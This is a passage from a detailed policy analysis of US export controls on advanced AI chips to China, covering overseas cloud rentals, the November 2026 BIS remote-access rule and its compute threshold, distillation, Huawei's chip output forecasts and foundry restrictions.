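The October 2023 rules required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), the rules didn't specify whether chips in a Malaysian company's data centre were "for" the Chinese company that rented them. The industry generally assumed they weren't. The AI Diffusion Rule would have treated such leasing as a violation, according to TechSpot, but the Trump administration set the rule aside in May 2025.

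The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that BIS could have acted earlier by attaching conditions to its licences for chips going to foreign data centres. Carnegie thinks BIS held back because officials didn't yet see remote access as an imminent threat. A reasonable argument for letting a rival rent chips instead of buying them is that the provider can later cut off the rival's access.

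That argument works better for running models than for training them. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 servers their company had rented there, then fly home with it. Cancelling the contract after that would not have undone the training.

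### How much compute Chinese companies rent

The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies have access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026, about 1 million of them rented from foreign clouds, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute expects the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented. The rented share would rise from 22% to 32%, and renting would account for 43% of the growth. The institute seems to have made this forecast before the November 2026 rule. It also urged American politicians to restrict China's access to foreign clouds.

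The Institute for Progress reached its totals by adding up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity on foreign clouds. Foreign cloud capacity is especially hard to measure because a rental usually leaves only a private contract and some bills, while a smuggled server may show up in customs data or an indictment. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The Institute for Progress's estimate is near the top of that range.

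King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, said the amount is unknown but calculated that even a modest share of American cloud compute could be raising China's total by more than 60%. The Institute for Progress figures imply a smaller increase of about 28%, with 1 million rented H100-equivalents added to 3.6 million from other sources.

The known deals suggest that a few large customers do much of the renting. According to 80,000 Hours, Tencent rents top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. Most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. The research firm SemiAnalysis says ByteDance is Oracle's largest customer. The two companies' biggest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, was expected to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents, or well over half a million H100-equivalents,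 in the summer of 2026. At that size, it alone would make up more than half of the Institute for Progress estimate, which might then be too low.

Renting probably matters more for training leading models than its share of total compute suggests. The Carnegie Endowment finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. A company can serve its users in China from many small groups of older or Chinese-made chips, but a large training run needs thousands of good chips in one place.

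### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, which means that it applies immediately while the public can still comment, in this case until 19 January 2027. (The rule refers to AI as "super intelligence" because a presidential order tells agencies to use that term.)

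Its main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips, or servers containing them, to certain data centres outside the United States. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of compute to companies covered by the headquarters test, such as Chinese firms and their foreign subsidiaries. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban such rentals outright.

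WilmerHale notes that data centres run by American companies get no exemption. Oracle would need a licence for new chips in Southeast Asia if it intended to rent enough of them to ByteDance, and so would a Norwegian company for new chips in Norway.

BIS counts the compute that all such customers use at a data centre. If 30 small Chinese companies each rent 26 H100s from the same data centre, their combined 780 chips exceed the threshold. BIS also adds up the compute used across "linked data centres", separate sites that share work and data so that they operate as one. A digital link is enough, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's training run over three connected buildings.

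A Chinese company could still try to rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. Training one large model on them would be very hard, because the chips must constantly exchange results, and connecting the sites to do this would probably make them count as linked under the rule. But the company could run finished models on them quite easily. The rule is therefore better designed to limit training than to limit how many people can use a Chinese model.

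The rule also covers chips that are already in place. Suppose a Thai company buys 5,000 B200s to serve local banks and a year later rents half of them to Alibaba. No chip has moved, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within a foreign country, which needs its permission. This applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers must now tell buyers about this requirement when they sell the chips, according to another article in the National Law Review (2026).

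Data centres that were already renting this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't say which prohibition such a licence would lift. In practice, the threat is that an operator won't get more American chips. That would seriously hurt a growing cloud company but hardly affect one that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out.

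An exception covers "commercial recommender systems", the software that suggests videos to TikTok users or products to online shoppers. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the Chinese company may use the compute only to rank, filter or suggest content. The exception excludes any system designed or used to generate new content. Because the same chips can do both jobs, enforcing the exception depends on someone being able to see what the customer is running. Heim and colleagues thought cloud providers could probably tell whether a customer was training a model or running a finished one, but a company that trains recommendation software and chatbots on the same cluster would be harder to check.

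### The five added countries

A separate rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who uses them. American companies are exempt but must file monthly reports listing the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the final destination, any additional end users, and the type and number of chips. The exemption covers only this country requirement, so an American company in Malaysia still needs a licence under the data-centre provision if it serves enough Chinese customers.

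When BIS reviews licence applications, it will consider how well each country enforces export controls and cooperates with American investigators. It also threatens to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or to impose new licence requirements on them. BIS has little power over a Malaysian data centre that no longer buys American chips, but the Malaysian government has more, and it has its own reasons to want good relations with Washington.

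There is some evidence that US threats to restrict chip shipments work. According to 80,000 Hours, Malaysia began to require permits for exports of AI chips after Washington made such a threat, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. Customs officers can stop servers at a port, but to stop rentals, Malaysia would have to supervise its data centres' contracts. It may be less willing to do that because it wants their investment.

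### How large the threshold is

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the number needed to exceed the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96, or 758 chips

A GB200 rack contains 72 Blackwell chips and has a TPP of 2,592,000. Four racks come to about 10.4 million and five to about 13 million. The first National Law Review article gives these numbers for current hardware:

| Hardware | TPP of each | Number that exceeds the threshold |
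|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is tiny compared with the clusters that American companies now use. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) describes SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that its computing equipment could draw 946 megawatts. The 758 H100s would fill 95 servers, which at 10.2 kilowatts each draw just under 1 megawatt. Colossus 2 could therefore draw nearly a thousand times as much electricity, and the difference in computing power is greater because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

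WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice as much. But a developer can do a lot with slightly less than 12,000,000 TPP. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. With 757 H100s:

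2,800,000 chip-hours ÷ (757 chips × 24 hours) ≈ 154 days

A company that stayed just under the threshold could therefore repeat that training run in about five months. A threshold high enough to exempt every ordinary business customer would also have exempted projects of that kind.

More recent Chinese models used larger clusters. Unemployment Labs, the group that found traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese models, tentatively estimated that some of the clusters behind them had about 2,900 to 4,300 chips. If those chips were B200s, each cluster's aggregate TPP was 104 million to 155 million, or 9 to 13 times the threshold. The 300 servers that the four engineers used in Malaysia would have had an aggregate TPP of 38 million if each held eight H100s. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover the training runs that matter most, but it will also cover a Chinese bank or carmaker that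 uses a few hundred chips for its foreign business.

### What a seller must now find out

A supplier needs a licence under the data-centre provision only if it has knowledge of the forbidden use. As in the smuggling cases, this could have given suppliers a reason not to ask about that use. BIS tried to prevent this by specifying what a supplier must do to show that it lacked knowledge.

The seller must get information from the data centre about how it checks its customers, and be able to show that information to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in China, or in another country covered by the headquarters test, directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

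If a Norwegian cloud company ordered 2,000 B300s from Nvidia and refused to discuss its customers because its contracts were confidential, Nvidia could have said under the old approach that it knew nothing about them. Now the refusal would legally count as knowledge, and Nvidia would have to get better answers, apply for a licence or turn down the order. A customer that was reluctant to show its equipment, as Megaspeed reportedly was, would also find it harder to order more. This presumption of knowledge largely answers Zittrain's worry that a duty based on knowledge encourages gatekeepers to stay passive.

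The seller must also look beyond the customer named on the rental contract. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the restriction covers a non-Chinese customer who trains models for a Chinese company, helps it train them or supplies it with models. A Singaporean start-up that rents 2,000 chips could therefore put its cloud provider over the threshold if its only client is in Shanghai. The seller would then have to check its customer's customer's customer, and Jensen Huang told senators that chips were diverted at that level.

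The presumption works much better against data centres that withhold their customer lists than against those that falsify them. A data centre can submit a list that omits a Chinese company renting half of its chips through a reseller. The seller doesn't have to audit the list, although it can't ignore an obvious warning sign. The seller's duty also applies only at the time of each sale. If the data centre changes its customers a month later, it needs permission, but the seller may not learn of the change until the next order. Sellers therefore have more influence over companies that are still expanding, such as the neoclouds of Southeast Asia, than over those that have finished buying.

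The duty doesn't always fall on Nvidia, either. When Nvidia sells chips to an American server maker, the server maker is normally the exporter. BIS can regulate both companies, but Nvidia may find it easier to rely on the server maker's checks than to repeat them.

### Doubts about BIS's authority

BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls. According to the law firm WilmerHale, the rule appears to claim new authority because it regulates a service that non-American companies provide, as well as the export of the chips they use. The firm isn't sure that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute BIS relies on, allows this. BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed more power from Congress.

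Some parts of the rule have a stronger legal basis than others. BIS has long required licences for exports that it expects to serve a forbidden purpose, so it has a fairly strong basis for telling Nvidia not to ship chips to a data centre that will mainly serve Alibaba. Its treatment of a change of use also has some legal support, because its regulations have long defined a transfer within a foreign country to include a change in an item's use or user. The legal basis is weakest for requiring a foreign operator to get a licence to keep serving an existing customer with chips the operator had bought lawfully.

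A company that objects to the rule may find it hard to get a court to review it. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's actions from the general law under which courts review federal agencies, so a company running a data centre might have to wait for a penalty and then dispute it. Few companies that need more American chips would want to do that. The rule could therefore change their behaviour for years, even if a court would eventually reject part of it.

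BIS also says some of the rentals were illegal all along, because the words "for an entity" in its 2023 rules covered a Chinese company that took more than half of a data centre's compute. It says companies that broke the rules should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions "contestable", and the first National Law Review article mocks BIS for announcing a prohibition that nobody had noticed for three years.

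BIS has a plausible case about a data centre built for a single Chinese customer, because in ordinary English those chips are "for" that customer. But BIS had told cloud companies in published guidance that computing services were outside its rules, the 50% test wasn't in the text of the 2023 rule, and the government let the practice grow openly. American courts generally expect an agency to give fair warning before it punishes anyone. The claim also gives operators a reason not to apply for the 90-day licence, since an application might reveal conduct that BIS considers a past offence.

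The old and new tests can give different results. If a Chinese company rents all 600 H100s in a small data centre, the total is 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but BIS would say the chips were exported for that company. If it rents 5,000 of the 20,000 H100s in a larger data centre, it uses only a quarter of the chips, but their total TPP is more than six times the new threshold.

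### Data centres in the United States and the Remote Access Security Act

A Chinese company can also rent chips in Virginia. The new rule doesn't stop this, because chips that stay in the United States aren't exported. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies probably do this already, though there is much less information about it. They seem to prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. If the new rule makes foreign chips harder to rent, some companies may accept that risk.

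The rule leaves out the United States, the country with the most AI compute. This gap is awkward if the aim is to deny access to compute. It is less serious for oversight, because American authorities can subpoena a cloud company in Virginia, and the company can disconnect a customer the same day.

Congress could close this gap through the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the Act would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access, through the internet or a cloud service, to items covered by the export regulations. Because those regulations cover items inside the United States as well as exported ones, BIS could require a licence before a company in Shanghai used H100s in Virginia. The Act would also remove most doubts about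 BIS's future power to regulate foreign cloud services. It would do little to support the claim that earlier rentals were illegal, and opponents could cite it as evidence that BIS had lacked the power.

The Act wouldn't restrict any rentals until BIS wrote new rules, and BIS would face the same choices about thresholds and exceptions. But those rules could place the main duties directly on cloud companies, as Heim and colleagues recommended, instead of reaching them through their chip suppliers. Republican senators David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Chris Coons have sponsored the Senate version. The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, according to WilmerHale, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it, alone or as part of another bill, before the session ends in early January 2027.

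### Learning from finished models

A Chinese developer can benefit from American compute without renting chips. It can send millions of questions to a leading American model, record the answers and train its own model to imitate them. This is called distillation, and many developers do it lawfully with their own models or with permission. CNAS (2026) uses the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale copying on behalf of a foreign adversary through unauthorised access, for example with false credentials. It says Anthropic and OpenAI have documented several named Chinese entities doing this. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months.

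The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models. Based on compute alone, researchers would expect Chinese models to be about 13 months behind, but in tests they are about six and a half months behind. 80,000 Hours compares the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips. If that is even roughly right, distillation helps Chinese developers considerably more than renting does, since rented chips provide only 22% of their compute. The comparison is imperfect because developers also need chips to train models on the copied answers, and the chips they rent are often their best.

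The new rule does little to prevent distillation. It might apply if an AI developer rented a large cluster in Malaysia and openly supplied Chinese companies with models from there, given BIS's broad reading of whom a data centre serves. It doesn't stop someone from using a false name to send questions to a model in an American data centre. The Remote Access Security Act might arguably let BIS regulate that too, since the answers come from controlled chips, but the AI developer would still have to spot the false account, and Nvidia has no role in any of this.

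### Enforcing the rule

BIS, which has to enforce the rule, spent about $55 million a year on export enforcement, according to CNAS's 2025 figure. But the number of large cases may be manageable. If Chinese companies rent 1 million H100-equivalents, those could fill about 1,300 clusters of the smallest size the rule covers, but most of the compute is probably in far fewer, much larger clusters. BIS could cover a good part of the market by starting with the dozen or so largest compute providers in Southeast Asia.

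Finding hidden rentals is harder, because neither inspections nor location checks show who is using a chip. The evidence is in contracts, payment records and network logs, mostly held by foreign companies that American subpoenas can't reach. The monthly reports on American companies in the five countries cover chip deliveries but give less information about who later rents the chips. A Chinese company can also rent through a subsidiary or a reseller whose owners are hard to trace.

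The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not be eager to enforce the rule either. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. BIS now decides which rentals to license, and under case-by-case review it could approve many without changing the rule.

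Even so, some customers and data centre operators seem to have reacted within weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has delayed its releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and Bloomberg's finding that Asian data centres now have spare capacity. Both reports are consistent with operators turning Chinese customers away before the 90 days are up, perhaps because they fear losing future deliveries from Nvidia more than they fear a BIS inspection.

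The effect is hard to attribute to the rule alone, because the government blacklisted Megaspeed and Nvidia announced stricter terms for foreign neoclouds in the same month. It could also fade if BIS grants licences generously. The operators' losses may also be temporary, because Amazon expects to be short of computing power through 2027 and other customers may want the chips that Chinese companies give up. Zhipu's next release dates and the licences that BIS grants by February 2027 will be better evidence of whether Chinese developers have lost the compute or just switched providers.

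## Buying or building other chips

A company that cannot buy or rent Nvidia's chips can look for chips from another designer. US law covers AMD, Google and Amazon as fully as Nvidia, so a buyer barred under that law gains little by turning to them. Chinese designers are much harder for the US government to control, although they still depend partly on memory, factories and machines from US allies.

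### AMD, Google and Amazon

AMD sells AI chips in much the same way as Nvidia, but accounts for only about 4% of the computing power in Epoch AI's count of recent shipments. Epoch AI (2026) attributes most of AMD's sales to Meta and Microsoft, based on estimates from 2024. AMD has therefore been more a second supplier to American hyperscalers than an alternative for buyers Nvidia turns away.

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which together make up about 30% of the same count, mostly stay in their designers' own data centres. According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of its TPUs. Customers normally have to rent Trainium chips from Amazon, so there is no sale for regulators to block and they have to regulate the rental instead. Amazon has a contract with whoever rents the chip, while Nvidia may be three contracts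 away from the people using a B200, so in-house chips may make it easier to oversee AI developers.

Broadcom, an American company that helps Google develop TPUs, was planning in April 2026 to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic. Once TPUs are in other companies' data centres, Google and Broadcom will have trouble finding out who uses them, as Nvidia does with its chips.

BIS's performance limits apply to chips of any brand. For example, a data centre that rented about 330 of Google's TPUv7s to Chinese companies would exceed the new remote-access threshold.

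Besides relying on TSMC, American designers depend on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for nearly all their high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. A buyer who switches from Nvidia to AMD is therefore still waiting for memory from the same factories. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in each of the next two years.

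As Nvidia's American rivals grow, the government has more companies to regulate, and chip buyers can more easily avoid the effects of informal pressure on Nvidia alone. Their growth does little to weaken a rule that binds all of these companies.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Those chips are equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Even at the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, Huawei's output is only 6% of Nvidia's.

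Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* rates one version more highly, placing it between the H100 and the H200. The number format may explain much of the difference between these assessments. The 950 can perform 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which the H100 doesn't handle natively, but only 1,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is 8,000 in either format, about half that of an H100.

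Huawei's main manufacturer is SMIC, China's leading foundry. American and Dutch controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so it uses older machines and exposes each wafer several times. This adds cost and gives defects more chances to appear. The share of usable chips, called the yield, falls quickly as each piece of silicon (a die) gets larger:

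yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die would have a yield of only 12%. By the same formula, the yield would be 18% for the dies of about 665 mm² in Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in the Ascend 950. These percentages are illustrative, but they suggest why Huawei moved to smaller dies even though each one does less work.

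Memory now limits Huawei more than yield does. In the last months of 2024, before US controls on HBM took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its share in 2026. Its estimate of this year's production shows how much Huawei still relies on foreign memory:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory that Chinese companies can make |
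| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese-made HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The two kinds of 950 together provide about 540,000 H100-equivalents, and the older 910Cs provide the remaining 340,000 or so. More than two-fifths of Huawei's computing power this year therefore depends on memory from abroad. The figure for smuggled memory is especially uncertain. Epoch AI inferred it from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly supply smugglers, and calls the result speculative.

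The memory shortage also bears on Jensen Huang's argument that refusing Chinese customers helps Huawei grow. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of those wafers to make millions of Ascend dies a month. If Huawei has enough silicon and too little memory, new customers can't do much to raise its output soon, although the extra revenue could pay for research and future factories.

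### Forecasts to 2028 and beyond

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is increasing its HBM production quickly. SemiAnalysis expects it to go from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It found that Huawei would produce around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year. The gap has two parts:

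gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these imply a gap in compute of nearly 200 times. By 2028, the memory ratio falls to 11, but the ratio of compute per gigabyte rises to about 9 as Nvidia's chips improve, so the gap is still about 100 times.

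This forecast is best read as a lower bound because it leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory, which make up half of the chips Huawei makes in 2026. But even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies could supply, it would make only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

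Huawei compares better with Nvidia on the speed at which chips read their memory, which often matters more than processing speed when running a finished model. By that measure, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 3% of Nvidia's. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting many of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, but draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems, according to Tom's Hardware. China can supply some of that extra electricity, but a larger system has more parts that can fail.

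There are fewer estimates for other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese designers produce. If so, the others together will add some 220,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. That may be too low, because IDC found that companies other than Nvidia and Huawei supplied 38% of the data-centre AI chips sold in China in the first half of the year, more than Huawei did. Those companies include AMD, and many of their chips may be weak, but Huawei's Chinese rivals don't seem negligible. They also compete with Huawei for CXMT's memory.

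Huawei's 2026 chip output is far too small to match American companies, but it could fill 44 clusters the size of the 20,000-H100 example that Sastry and colleagues use. Cutting China off from Nvidia's chips therefore can't prevent a determined Chinese government from assembling one large cluster.

### The cost of switching

A developer who changes chips also has to change software. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, while Huawei's Ascend chips use a system called CANN. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Even when the software works, it may use the chip less efficiently. Based on its specifications, Huawei's 910C should perform nearly 80% as well as Nvidia's H100, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performs about 60% as well,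 according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

Switching from Nvidia to Huawei could become easier. Huawei has added hardware to the Ascend 950 that supports the style of programming CUDA uses, and has released much of CANN's code. Developers who move to Ascend also find faults that Huawei's engineers can fix. Epoch AI thinks this could improve the chips' real performance faster than their specifications suggest, but also that CANN is still years behind and that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can. Huang's argument is stronger for software than for output, because customers who are refused Nvidia's chips can help Huawei improve its software but can't get it more memory.

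### Chinese designs from foreign foundries

A Chinese company can also design its own chip and have a foreign foundry make it. In 2020, BIS extended the US foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC. But in 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die that TSMC had made.

TSMC notified the Commerce Department and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but Epoch AI describes it as a shell company through which Huawei bought roughly $500 million of wafers in 2024. A teardown of the 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, also found TSMC dies, along with Korean memory, so the dies supported Huawei's production well after the discovery.

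TSMC had the design files and made the silicon, but it still didn't prevent the dies from reaching Huawei. A foundry can measure what a chip does much more easily than it can find out whom the chip is for. In November 2024 the department sent TSMC a letter that required it to halt shipments to Chinese customers of AI chips made with 7-nanometre or more advanced processes, according to Reuters' *U.S. Ordered TSMC to Halt Shipments to China of Chips* (2024). (A smaller number of nanometres generally means a more advanced process.)

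BIS followed with a broader rule in January 2025. A foundry had to presume that any logic chip made at 16 nanometres or below that met certain other criteria was a restricted data-centre chip. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that a foundry could overcome the presumption in three ways. A designer that BIS had approved or authorised could attest that the chip's performance was below the limits. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company could attest that the finished chip had too few transistors to be a powerful AI chip. The basic limit was 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

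The November 2026 rule removes the transistor-count routes for designers from China and many other countries, including designers whose ultimate parent company is based in one of them. TSMC can no longer clear a Chinese customer's chip by checking its specifications. BIS must have approved or authorised the designer, or someone must get a licence. The approved list includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and two Taiwanese companies, but no mainland Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*.

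TSMC responded within days by telling staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a licence. It generally limited unlicensed customers to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. It also began looking more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States or Europe. Some Chinese AI chip designers had been using its 7-nanometre process until the day the rule took effect. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many chips they got, so it's hard to tell how much compute China will lose because of the change.

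As with data centres, BIS makes the supplier presume the worst, but the presumption for foundries also covers many harmless products. *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes a source who said the rule affects processors for phones and self-driving cars and would delay many start-ups in Asia. As Holland & Knight point out, designers based in Israel can't become "authorised", so those without approved status face immediate disruption.

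The rule still depends on knowing who the designer is. A company in Taiwan that secretly worked for Huawei might pass, as Sophgo allegedly did under looser rules. The rule also doesn't restrict what SMIC makes for Huawei inside China.

### Whether the controls sped up China's chip industry

China was trying to make its own chips before the United States restricted AI chip exports. The government set up a national semiconductor investment fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and a second one of 204 billion yuan in 2019. Cambricon was founded in 2016. Alibaba founded T-Head in 2018, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips the same year. By July 2022, three months before BIS restricted AI chip exports to China, SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips.

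But American pressure began before the AI chip controls of October 2022. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020, so some of what Chinese companies did before 2022 was already a response to that pressure. The early dates show only that the controls on AI chips didn't start the effort.

A third national fund followed in 2024 with 344 billion yuan. The second fund had been about 50% larger than the first, and the third was about 67% larger than the second. So spending was already rising quickly before the controls, and it accelerated a little after them.

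The change in demand is better evidence that the controls helped Chinese designers. Chinese AI companies had relied overwhelmingly on Nvidia, and many had little reason to put up with Huawei's immature software. The research firm TrendForce forecast in December 2025 that Chinese suppliers would take about half of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026. The controls also changed what engineers worked on. Because SMIC can't print the smallest transistors, Huawei plans to stack layers of logic in its Ascend chips from 2030, a technique it calls LogicFolding.

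*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that the January 2026 decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 did not appear to alter China's push for its own chips, which it describes as long-standing. This is only modest evidence that the controls are not driving that push, because the paper was written a month after the decision, and Chinese companies that had already lost access once had reason to doubt that the new access would last. The paper adds that each extra monitoring condition gives a country more reason to rely on its own compute, which partly supports the critics.

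The H200 decision also shows that refusing to sell chips can withhold a lot of computing power in the short term. Some researchers estimated that the decision would let Chinese companies buy almost 1 million H200s. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so these chips would have provided more computing power than all the chips Huawei makes in 2026.

Unlike the evidence on demand, the evidence on supply suggests that the controls hold Huawei back. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to the controls on memory and lithography, and the compromises in Huawei's 2026 chips support this. Without any controls, Huawei could presumably have ordered much better chips from TSMC.

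The controls on Nvidia's sales have probably helped Huawei gain customers and improve its software sooner than it otherwise would have, but the controls on memory and chipmaking machines have kept it from making enough chips to take full advantage. Ball may still be right that American controls will stop working once China has a leading-edge chip industry, but Epoch AI's forecasts put that point after 2030.

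### Doing more with less compute

Better training methods let a developer get the same results from fewer chips. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Later work by Epoch AI, published in 2025, found somewhat faster gains. At the central rate:

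compute needed = original compute × 2^(−months ÷ 8)

After two years, a developer needs only an eighth as much compute to train an equally good model. A cluster of 757 H100s could have repeated DeepSeek's 2024 training run for V3 in 154 days. With the methods of December 2026, the same chips could train a model that matches V3 in about 19 days. A fixed threshold such as BIS's 12,000,000 TPP therefore becomes twice as permissive every eight months.

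The usual reply is that better methods help the leaders too. If everyone can do twice as much with each chip, a company with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective compute. Epoch AI similarly argues that methods needing less memory bandwidth would ease Nvidia's shortage as well as Huawei's. Leading developers may gain more, because they can run the large experiments that test new ideas. But scarcity gives Chinese developers a strong incentive to use their chips well, and published research and distillation spread many of the leaders' advances.

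The reply is convincing if the aim is to stay ahead of China. It fails if the aim is to keep everyone from building a system above some fixed level of danger, because cheaper training eventually puts that level within reach of smaller clusters. A simple model gives the length of the delay:

delay in months = 8 × log₂(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

The delay is about 27 months if the leader has 10 times as much compute as the follower, and about 37 months if it has 25 times as much. The model assumes that the follower adds no chips and learns every new method immediately. The delay would be shorter if the follower added chips and longer if new methods were kept secret. In either case, pressure on chip sellers delays the follower, which is useful only if governments or developers use the extra time.

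### Pressure on the toolmakers

Some supporters of export controls would rather apply pressure further up the supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which TSMC uses for its best chips. Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked the first sale of one to China in 2019. Chinese chipmakers bought older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead, spending more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). More than 300 are now thought to be running in Chinese factories, where they make Huawei's Ascend chips, among other things.

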